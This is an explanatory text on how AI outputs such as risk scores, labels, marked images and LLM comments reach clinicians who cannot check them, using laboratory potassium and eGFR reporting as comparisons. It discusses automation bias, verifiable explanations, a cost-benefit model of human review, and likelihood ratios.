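# Presenting AI outputs to clinicians and other experts who cannot check them directly

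## Laboratory results as an example of answers used without checking

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems give clinicians risk scores, readings of scans, diagnoses and written advice. An *output* is the number, label, marked image or text that such a system gives the expert. *Checking* an output means finding out whether that particular output is right, without relying on the system that produced it. Clinicians often have no way to do this, or no time, and how well they use outputs then depends heavily on how the system presents them. For decades, clinicians have likewise acted every day on laboratory results that they could not reproduce themselves.

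### From blood sample to screen

Suppose a patient's blood potassium comes back at 6.5 mmol/L (millimoles per litre). Nerves and muscles, including the heart, need potassium within narrow limits. *Impact of potassium test sample rejections on routine laboratory service, South Africa* gives the normal range as 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L and defines hyperkalaemia as potassium above 5.5. Persistent hyperkalaemia can stop the heart or paralyse the breathing muscles, so a result of 6.5 requires a quick decision.

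To produce a potassium result, the laboratory separates the cells in a blood sample from the fluid with a centrifuge, and an analyser measures the potassium in the fluid. Much of what goes wrong happens before these steps. *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* explains that about 98% of the body's potassium is inside cells, so red cells that burst during sampling (haemolysis) release potassium into the fluid and raise the reading while the patient's own level stays normal. Haemolysis is common. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites one emergency department where 32% of all samples showed some haemolysis. Central analysers therefore also measure the red pigment that leaks from the broken cells and report it as a haemolysis index. In an Irish case described in *Spuriously low sodium and calcium* (2020), an index of 2 was enough for the system to block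 the potassium result automatically.

A person usually also checks a value as extreme as 6.5. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* describes a hospital where, in 2010, technicians either repeated the test or examined the specimen and the patient's earlier results before reporting such a value. Laboratories also run "delta checks", which catch tubes labelled with the wrong name by comparing a new result with the patient's previous ones (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*).

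The clinician then sees the number on a screen with its unit and reference interval, the range that holds the central 95% of results in a healthy comparison group. About one healthy person in twenty therefore falls outside it. A flag marks a value beyond the interval, and earlier values show whether the potassium has jumped or has been high for months. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the report to identify the patient, the test, the date and the laboratory, to give units where they apply, and to mention any specimen that failed the laboratory's standards. The laboratory must also make its reference intervals available to whoever ordered the test.

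Laboratories telephone clinicians about dangerous results. British guidance by Croal and Godber (2026), *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results*, asks laboratories to communicate a potassium of 2.5 or lower, or 6.5 or higher, within two hours. Staff should first exclude haemolysis, an old sample, and contamination with EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes. The caller gives the patient's name and date of birth, the value with its unit, the time of the request, and any relevant history. The laboratory records who told whom and when. The thresholds are partly convention. *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia* reports that under an Ontario guideline, the laboratory would pass on an outpatient's potassium of 6.5 only between 8 in the morning and 8 in the evening, while laboratories in Calgary must notify the clinician at any hour. Most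 abnormal results prompt no call. DBTH, a National Health Service trust in England, tells its clinicians that the laboratory telephones only values outside the critical limits and reports the rest through the electronic system. Croal and Godber explain that calls are limited because too many would overwhelm both the laboratory and the wards.

### What stands behind the number

The clinician sees none of the work that makes the value dependable. Before a US laboratory reports results from a new analyser, the eCFR requires it to show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision, and that the reference interval suits its own patients. On every day of testing, staff run two control samples of different concentrations and may release patients' results only if the controls are within set limits. If a control fails, they must review every patient result since the last acceptable run.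 At least every six months, they test the analyser against materials that span its range, from near zero to near the top.

Outsiders check the laboratory too. An approved programme sends it at least five samples, three or more times a year, and compares its results with target values. A potassium result must be within 0.3 mmol/L of the target, so if the target is 6.5, a reading from 6.2 to 6.8 passes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) allowed a difference of 0.5. Regulators tightened the limit in 2022, and the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) gives improved accuracy in testing technology since the older rules took effect in 1994 as a reason. A US laboratory also needs a certificate under CLIA, the law behind these rules. Many laboratories elsewhere are accredited under ISO 15189, an international standard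 whose 2022 edition requires a system for communicating critical results. When a US laboratory discovers that it has reported a wrong value, it must promptly tell the clinician, issue a corrected report and keep copies of the original and corrected reports.

Finally, and most simply, the clinician can repeat the test. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* notes that clinicians often do so, which means longer stays and more needles. A quick bedside reading may miss the problem. *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results* points out that blood gas analysers cannot detect haemolysis, and a second damaged sample can repeat the error of the first. The clinician can also check the patient, since excess potassium that exists only in the tube causes no muscle weakness and no change in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's electrical activity.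 These signs are worth checking because treating a false result can do harm. *Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram* warns that insulin and similar drugs can drive a normal potassium dangerously low.

Clinicians cannot re-run the assay, and few could explain how the analyser works, but they use the result well. They know what a potassium of 6.5 means for the heart, the two or three usual causes of a false reading, and whom to call. They still rely on a great deal of checking, but laboratory staff do most of it, largely on samples whose values are already known. Clinicians investigate an individual result only when it does not fit the patient.

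### The argument from everyday medicine

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020) use the laboratory as part of their case against the view, held by many researchers and officials, that AI must be explainable before clinicians can rely on it. They had built Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital that estimates every hour each adult patient's risk of developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. Its model is a "black box", meaning that users cannot follow how the inputs lead to the score.

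They argue that people who demand explanations assume clinicians have the technical skill to examine a model and want to focus on software instead of patients. But clinicians, they say, already act on information without understanding how it was produced. Non-specialists know how often a laboratory test detects a disease and how often it correctly clears a healthy person, yet they "often lack insight into how exactly laboratory tests function". Clinicians trust the tests because regulation keeps them reliable. They also sometimes act without fully understanding what causes a disease. Specialists do not agree on how to define sepsis and only partly understand how it arises, so it is unclear what a good explanation of a sepsis score would contain.

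*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* makes the same point with magnetic resonance imaging and paracetamol, which clinicians also use without fully understanding them. Such examples have not settled whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

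Instead of explaining the model, the Duke team tested it on the hospital's own patients. They gave a few clinical experts access during a three-month silent period before launch, registered a trial in advance, and had an outside safety board oversee it. With clinicians, they wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label, which listed the model's measured performance and included a warning against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. A nurse also watched the scores and phoned the emergency physician about every high-risk patient. In effect, the team rebuilt, for one model in one hospital, much of what already supports every potassium result.

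Read this way, the argument shows only that experts can work well with an opaque source when somebody else has made it dependable, and Sendak and colleagues call the regulation of machine learning in healthcare "nascent". They were also describing their own product, and the trial of its effect on patients was still under way. One of their observations is slight evidence against the thesis. The nurses began opening the patient's record before they called a physician, because the physician wanted clinical grounds and not just a risk category. Sendak and colleagues conclude that model outputs need no explanation but that clinical decisions do, and that somebody has to get from the output to the decision.

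### What clinicians now receive from AI

AI outputs come in several forms, and the laboratory comparison suits some better than others. Sepsis Watch produces a *score*. It shows patients who score above 60% in red, and at that threshold one flag in five is correct. IDx-DR produces a *label*. It checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and returns a decision on whether to refer the patient. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018 to do this without a physician's review. A third form is the *marked image*, such as an X-ray overlaid with a heat map whose colours show how much weight the AI gave to each region.

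The fourth form is the *written answer*, which comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in writing. An LLM might add a comment under a set of blood results to say what they suggest. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or have no support in their sources. For example, a comment might say that the potassium "has risen from 5.9 last week" when the patient had no test last week, and a reader could not detect the error from the wording.

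Judging any of these outputs right or wrong requires a *reference standard*, the test or later outcome that people use to decide the right answer. For potassium, it is a material of known concentration or an agreed reference method. For retinal photographs, it is usually the verdict of specialists, and Hanhart and Zohar point out that this standard includes the specialists' disagreements. For sepsis, Sendak and colleagues had to choose among competing definitions.

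### Where the comparison is weak

The most obvious difference is that many AI outputs lack the supports that laboratory results have. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a commentary on quality assurance, finds no standardised protocols for testing how an AI tool performs in the place that uses it. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that even in laboratory medicine, many AI applications are supported mainly by past data or by tests in the laboratory that built them, and that a model that works in one laboratory may do worse in another. Blackman and Veerapen cite a retinal model that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. This gap is not inevitable, and *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes treating clinical AI like any other measuring instrument,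 with reference cases as the standards.

Hanhart and Zohar argue that an algorithm, unlike a colleague who is wrong about one patient, is wrong about whole groups of patients at once, and that nobody can question it or hold it to account. Laboratory analysers can also be wrong about many patients at once, since a bad batch of reagent can shift every potassium result of the morning, but these errors are noticed sooner. Control samples are meant to expose a bad batch the same day, whereas the Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of American hospitals and it took an outside study to show that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Clinicians cannot question an analyser either, but they can telephone the people who run it.

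A second weakness lies in what the number is about. Potassium is one substance, present in the tube, and a manufacturer can make up a sample that contains a known amount of it. Sepsis Watch combines medical history, vital signs and laboratory values into an estimate of something that has not happened yet, and there is no vial of known sepsis risk to run each morning. The faults of a potassium result are also few and have names, which is why a haemolysis index can exist. A model with many inputs has no such short list. (Estimated kidney function, which laboratories calculate from a blood measurement and facts such as age, lies somewhere between the two.)

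Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, raises two related objections to comparing AI with poorly understood drugs. The first is that some AI systems keep changing as new data come in, while a drug's mechanism stays the same. This objection has less force for now, because the diagnostic systems that Hanhart and Zohar discuss stay fixed once regulators have cleared them. The second is that success in a population does not establish success for a particular patient. That is also true of a reference interval, but the 6.5 itself is a measurement of this patient's blood, and only its interpretation relies on data from other people. A risk score relies on such data throughout.

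Finally, a potassium result leaves the decision open. An output such as "Refer this patient", or a paragraph that recommends a treatment, already includes the step from finding to action, and the clinician can only follow it or resist it. Hanhart and Zohar observe that a clinician using IDx-DR has a verdict and a photograph but no way to test one against the other. Such outputs leave more room for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. This can lead to *over-reliance*, which means following an output that is wrong. (Rejecting one that is right is under-reliance.) Clinicians can over-rely on laboratory values too, for example by giving insulin for a falsely high potassium of 6.5 to a patient with healthy kidneys and a normal ECG. But the haemolysis index will often have caught that result before the clinician sees it, while an LLM's comment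 recommending the same insulin may not have gone through any similar check.

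## What makes an output easy or hard for an expert to check

How easily a clinician can check an AI output depends on what evidence would settle the question, and on whether the clinician can get that evidence in time and understand it. Clinicians who doubt a potassium of 6.5 can soon get an answer by sending a second sample. A doctor can check in seconds whether an AI has drawn a box around a polyp correctly, but will never be able to check an AI's estimate of a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack.

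### What would settle the question

An expert can sometimes check an output by looking at the input again. During a colonoscopy, software can draw a box on the live video around a possible polyp, a growth on the wall of the bowel. The endoscopist steers back to the spot and sees whether it is a growth or a fold. Similarly, when software marks a fracture on an X-ray, the doctor can follow the edge of the bone to see whether it breaks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two randomised trials of the colonoscopy software. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, rose from 40% to 55% in one trial and from 20% to 29% in the other. A pathologist still has to determine what kind of growth the endoscopist has found.

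Other outputs concern something that people cannot see in the input. An AI system can predict from an ECG that a patient's heart pumps weakly, but a cardiologist may find nothing in the same tracing to confirm it. An ultrasound scan of the heart can check the prediction, but it requires an appointment and somebody's time on a machine.

A sepsis warning is a prediction about the next hours or days. Doctors could check it by waiting, but if they take it seriously, they will treat the patient instead. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases, the warnings were right about 20 patients, but the records will show only ten cases of sepsis. More effective treatment would make the warnings look even less accurate. When a patient receives antibiotics and stays well, the chart doesn't show whether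 the warning was a false alarm or the treatment worked.

For some outputs, one patient's outcome is not enough to check whether the output was right. If a calculator gives a patient a 7% risk of a heart attack within ten years, neither a heart attack nor ten years without one would show that the figure was wrong. The outcome would also do little to distinguish this calculator from a rival that gives the same patient 14%. A heart attack would favour the rival by two to one, which is weak evidence, and ten years without one would favour the first calculator by 93 to 86, which is almost no evidence. Among 1,000 such patients, however, the first calculator predicts about 70 heart attacks and the rival about 140, so counting the heart attacks would show which calculator was closer.

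The benefit of a treatment not given is even harder to check. If an AI system advises against a blood thinner and the patient then has a stroke, nobody can find out whether the drug would have prevented it. Only comparing groups of patients can show how often the drug prevents strokes.

The usual definition of over-reliance, following an output that is wrong, works poorly in such cases. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that both applicants will repay, and one of them defaults. By the usual definition, the bank relied on the AI appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, although it could not have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, so that following the AI is appropriate when there is good reason to expect it to do better than the person. This is fairer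 to a clinician who follows a good system and has bad luck, but it requires measuring how well both the system and the clinician perform, which again takes many patients.

Written answers often mix claims that differ in how they can be checked. An LLM's comment on a potassium result might include four claims: the value has risen since last week, failing kidneys are the likely cause, the level will fall by tomorrow, and one drug will suit this patient better than another. The clinician can check the first in the record and the second with further tests. The third has to wait until tomorrow, by which time treatment may have changed the result, and the fourth can never be settled. A clinician who confirms the first claim may feel that they have checked the whole comment.

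### Time, skill and missing data

Even when evidence exists that would settle whether an output is correct, a clinician may not be able to use it, most often probably for lack of time. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the checking of an LLM's medical answer into three steps. The first is to open the cited sources and see whether they exist and contain what the answer attributes to them. This is straightforward, but a recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is genuine. The second step, which is slow, is to check whether the model has interpreted the sources properly, including the limits of each study and the patients it excluded. The third, about which Ashoo remarks, "who has the time", is to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits the particular patient.

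Ashoo then asks why anyone should use AI if checking the answer means repeating the work. The question is fair for routine answers, but it is a weaker objection when the AI suggests a diagnosis the physician would otherwise have overlooked, which may be worth an hour of checking. Ashoo allows for this use.

Skill matters even when checking an output only requires looking at it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.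 The groups were tiny, with three readers in each if the researchers divided them equally, but less experienced readers seem to have found the same false marks harder to dismiss.

Experts may also lack the information they need to check an output, however skilled they are. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) assesses 1,469 LLM responses from African primary care. Evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%). One response stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note did not mention hydration. Even a specialist could not tell from the note alone whether this was true, but someone who had examined the patient could. Another response misread "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, a mistake the person who wrote the note would see at once. A third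 treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, at an altitude of about 1,800 metres. A good doctor who had only worked at sea level might well have agreed with the AI.

Sometimes experts lack the data on other patients that they need to check an output. According to Sánchez, the study that exposed the Epic Sepsis Model's flaws covered 38,455 hospital stays and found that about 88% of the alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had seen these alerts one patient at a time, and even a good model gives some false alarms. They could not tell from the bedside how often the alerts were false or how many sepsis cases the model missed.

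### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't make this possible. Many researchers had hoped that experts could judge whether to follow an AI if it gave its reasons.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the AI says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who receives only a "yes" can either solve the maze, which makes the AI pointless, or trust the answer blindly. But if the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.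 The search for a colouring can be enormous, but checking one only requires looking at each connection in turn.

Cheap checking can make even a poor AI useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI classifies 10% of images correctly, its user classifies 80% correctly, and the user can always tell when the AI is right. The user accepts the AI's answer for that 10% and works out the other 90% alone, which gives

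0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

Together, the user and the AI score 82%, slightly better than either does alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. If the same user could not tell right answers from wrong ones, they would do best to ignore the AI.

The maze also shows that one answer can be easier to check than its opposite. A valid path proves that the answer is "yes", but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it is "no", because there may be another path. A "no" also comes with no path to check. Similarly, a doctor can inspect every box that the software draws on an image, but has to read all of an unmarked image to confirm that it is clean. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection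 rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it is a reason to worry more about what the software leaves unmarked than about its false marks.

An explanation can help without settling the matter. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still save enough effort to be useful. They also describe a harder maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They expect that drawing one route would help very little, because the person would still have to find the other two, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would make the comparison easy. If these conjectures are right, they matter for medicine, because diagnosis often resembles the maze with three exits, in that a convincing argument for pneumonia does not show that the argument for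 heart failure is weaker.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published studies. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and the pair outperformed both in only three. Even in those three, teams that saw just the AI's answer and its confidence score also outperformed both, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern may be this clean partly because Fok and Weld judged which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. The five successes are one maze task and four kinds of question answering. The only clinical comparison, on treating sepsis, is among the failures.

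Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which features had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely exposes an error. The AI can reach a wrong answer from features that look sensible, and when it reaches a right answer from odd features, a person who notices them may reject it. There are exceptions, such as when an AI system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, which gives the doctor good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

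Fok and Weld also conclude that, for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to verify the answer matters much more than its *faithfulness*, meaning how well it describes what produced the output. A valid path through the maze is proof however the AI found it. The risk is that explanations that offer nothing to verify can still persuade people. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

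Sánchez uses a similar idea to explain two sets of results that seem to conflict. AI helped doctors find cancers and polyps in large trials, but in a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to the LLM GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can check a marked spot with little effort, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the physicians in the trial could not tell when to accept GPT-4's better answer. The trial did not test this explanation, and its investigators also suspected that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

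A recent proof in mathematics is an extreme case of an answer that is easy to check and hard to understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the proof itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that several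 programs were used because Lean relies on a small core program to accept or reject every proof, and a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others as well. Mathematicians can know that the proof is correct even though, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, they are still struggling to follow the argument. Medicine often lacks an agreed, precise statement of what is to be checked, as the dispute over defining sepsis shows, and no program can derive a patient's diagnosis step by step from accepted axioms.

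### How well clinicians check in practice

Clinicians often miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

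| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more often than right. All of them could re-examine the image for as long as they liked. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the supposed AI when it suggested a category that was too high.

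The drop is the difference between readings made with a right suggestion and those made with a wrong one, so it includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but gives little indication of how often this happens in a screening clinic.

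Text may be harder to check than images. Ashoo reports on a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, and caught 15.8% of them. About 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which is perhaps the most worrying finding, because human review is usually defended on the grounds that people look harder when it matters. Ashoo points out that the encounters were simulated and the participants junior, so experienced physicians might do better. But training may not be enough. Ashoo also cites a trial in which faulty LLM advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI education.

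In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians learn from what happens to their patients. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were in fact meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

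In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the true effect was 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. They were almost exactly right about the supposedly less sensitive patients, but the favourable label led them to overestimate the drug's effect in the "highly sensitive" group.

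In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest. They did not notice that the labels were meaningless or that the drug didn't work.

The physicians' own decisions help to explain this. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and left only three untreated, far too few to show how many people recover without the drug. The physician treated about 17 of the other 30. Fewer of these patients recovered overall because fewer received a drug that worked, so a physician who went by the general impression would conclude that the label was right. About 70% of the treated patients recovered in both groups, which was evidence against the label, but physicians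 had to compare the groups deliberately to see it. An AI label can therefore influence which patients receive treatment, and so change the evidence that might have shown the label was wrong.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The participants had only stated online that they were doctors, they knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI system had passed any tests. A doctor in that position might reasonably defer to a classification, as doctors do with established guidelines. Deference excuses the treatment decisions better than the ratings, because each physician had seen 60 outcomes by the time they gave the ratings. In real practice, doctors have far more information about each patient, but the outcomes usually come later and in a less orderly way, often after another doctor has taken over.

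### When review is worth the effort

If clinicians catch some errors and miss others, it is worth asking when they should review an output at all. The following model is only an illustration, and it needs six quantities:

- *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.
- *H* is the harm from a wrong output that nobody catches.
- *c* is the cost of one review.
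- *f* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules.
- *h* is the harm from overruling a right output.

Without review, the average harm per output is p·H. With review, the uncaught errors still cost p·(1 − d)·H, and there are two new costs: the review itself and the right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review pays when the harm it prevents is greater than these new costs:

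p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·h

Experts sometimes overrule right answers. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. The AI helped overall: clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing its recommendation and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. But in 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's recommendation had matched the clinician's correct initial diagnosis. The two matched in 801 assessments, so this happened in about 4% of them. When clinicians disagreed with the AI and rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was right in only 32% of cases, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of the others.

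Suppose a review counts as 1 unit of harm, an uncaught error as 100 and a wrongly overruled output as 10. Suppose also that 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer overrules 4% of the right ones. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.95 × 0.04 × 10 = 1.38. A reviewer who catches 16% of errors, about the rate among the junior clinicians, prevents 0.05 × 0.16 × 100 = 0.8 units of harm per output, so the review does more harm than it prevents. A reviewer who catches 80% prevents 4 units, which makes the review clearly worthwhile. The two sides are equal at a catch rate of about 28%.

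Review is harder to justify when the AI makes fewer errors. If only 3.4% of outputs are wrong, as in the African primary care study, the reviewer has to catch about 41% of the errors to break even. Review is easier to justify when errors are more serious. If an uncaught error does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, even the reviewer who catches 16% of errors prevents 8 units of harm per output at the original error rate, easily enough to justify the review. A low catch rate therefore doesn't justify skipping review where a mistake could kill someone, though it is a strong reason to have other safeguards besides review.

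The model treats the error rate and the catch rate as independent, which is probably too simple. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so the catch rate could fall as the AI improves. The model also doesn't distinguish between reviewing every output and reviewing only those that seem doubtful. Reviewing only the doubtful ones can save much of the work if they are in fact wrong more often.

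In these terms, Fok and Weld's useful explanations lower *c* or raise *d*. A box around a polyp does both, at least for what the software has marked. An explanation that is merely persuasive may lower *d*, because the reader stops looking. For the 7% ten-year risk, *d* is close to zero. A doctor may notice that somebody entered the wrong age, but cannot tell from one patient whether the figure should have been 14%. The left-hand side is zero for errors of that kind, however much harm they do, and reviewing the outputs one at a time takes effort without catching them.

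## Reporting a score: cut-offs, probabilities and likelihood ratios

Clinicians who cannot check an individual patient's score can still use it well if they know how much it should change their opinion. Often they don't know, because they are shown only a number or a red flag. Laboratories have more practice at reporting scores. Most values on a blood report are measurements, but one of the most common, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is a score calculated with a formula. It estimates how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute.

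### Estimated kidney function

To measure filtration directly, staff have to give the patient a tracer and follow how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories instead measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, and put the result into a formula. The current American formula is the 2021 CKD-EPI equation:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (women only)

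Scr is the level of creatinine in the blood serum, in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. "Min" and "max" are the smaller and the larger of the two values in brackets, so the estimate falls much faster once creatinine rises above κ.

A 60-year-old woman has a creatinine of 1.2. Dividing that by 0.7 gives 1.714, which is above 1, so the first creatinine term is 1 and the second is 1.714^(−1.2) = 0.524. The age term is 0.9938^60 = 0.689. Her eGFR is therefore 142 × 0.524 × 0.689 × 1.012, or about 52.

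A patient's report gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 52 mL/min/1.73 m², where 1.73 m² is a standard body surface area. Such reports often add the stage, here G3a, which covers 45 to 59. Clinicians know to lower the doses of some drugs. They also know to repeat the test, because chronic kidney disease means damage or poor function that lasts at least three months.

The report usually leaves out the typical error. Researchers express it as P30, which *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* defines as the proportion of estimates within 30% of the measured rate. For an estimate of 52, "within 30%" means a true rate between 40 and 74, a range that includes parts of three stages. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, a study of 100 Brazilian patients, found that 77% of estimates were within 30% among the 73 patients whose measured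 rate was below 60. The study was small and used the 2009 version of the equation without its adjustment for race, so the figure is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the current version.

The report also doesn't list the patients for whom the formula fails. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes age, sex, weight, height and race as stand-ins for muscle mass, which the laboratory doesn't measure. The estimate is too low for a bodybuilder, who makes more creatinine than the formula assumes, and too high for a patient who is frail or has lost a leg. The formula also assumes that the creatinine level is steady. If the kidneys stop working in the morning, that afternoon's eGFR may still look normal because creatinine takes time to build up. Doctors learn these exceptions in training, much as they learn about haemolysis and potassium.

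The choice of formula also changes the number. American laboratories used to adjust the estimate upwards for Black patients, until a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory use the 2021 equation, which has no race term. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the new equation gives estimates that are slightly too low for Black people and slightly too high for everyone else. It adds that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without the values for Black patients. If the woman's creatinine were 1.05, the 2021 equation would give her 61 and the 2009 equation 58, so whether she fell below the threshold of 60 would depend on which equation her laboratory used.

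### From raw number to likelihood ratio

An AI system can report a score to a clinician as a raw number, a flag, a probability or a likelihood ratio. Suppose a system scores patients from 0 to 100 for a disease that 2% of them have. A *raw number* such as 43 shows only that the patient ranks above someone who scored 30. A clinician without experience of the system cannot tell whether 43 is alarming.

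A *flag* appears when the score passes a cut-off. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Clinicians who see a flag also need the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease.

Even with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, most flags can be wrong, which many people would not expect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have the disease. The system flags 16 of them, but it also flags 98 (10%) of the 980 people without the disease. Only 16 of the 114 flagged people are ill, so the positive predictive value is 14%. The absence of a flag is more informative in this case, since only 4 of the 886 unflagged people have the disease.

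The same calculation is shorter with odds. A prevalence of 2% means odds of 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is how many times more common it is in people with the disease than in people without it, here 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8/57, or 14% as before.

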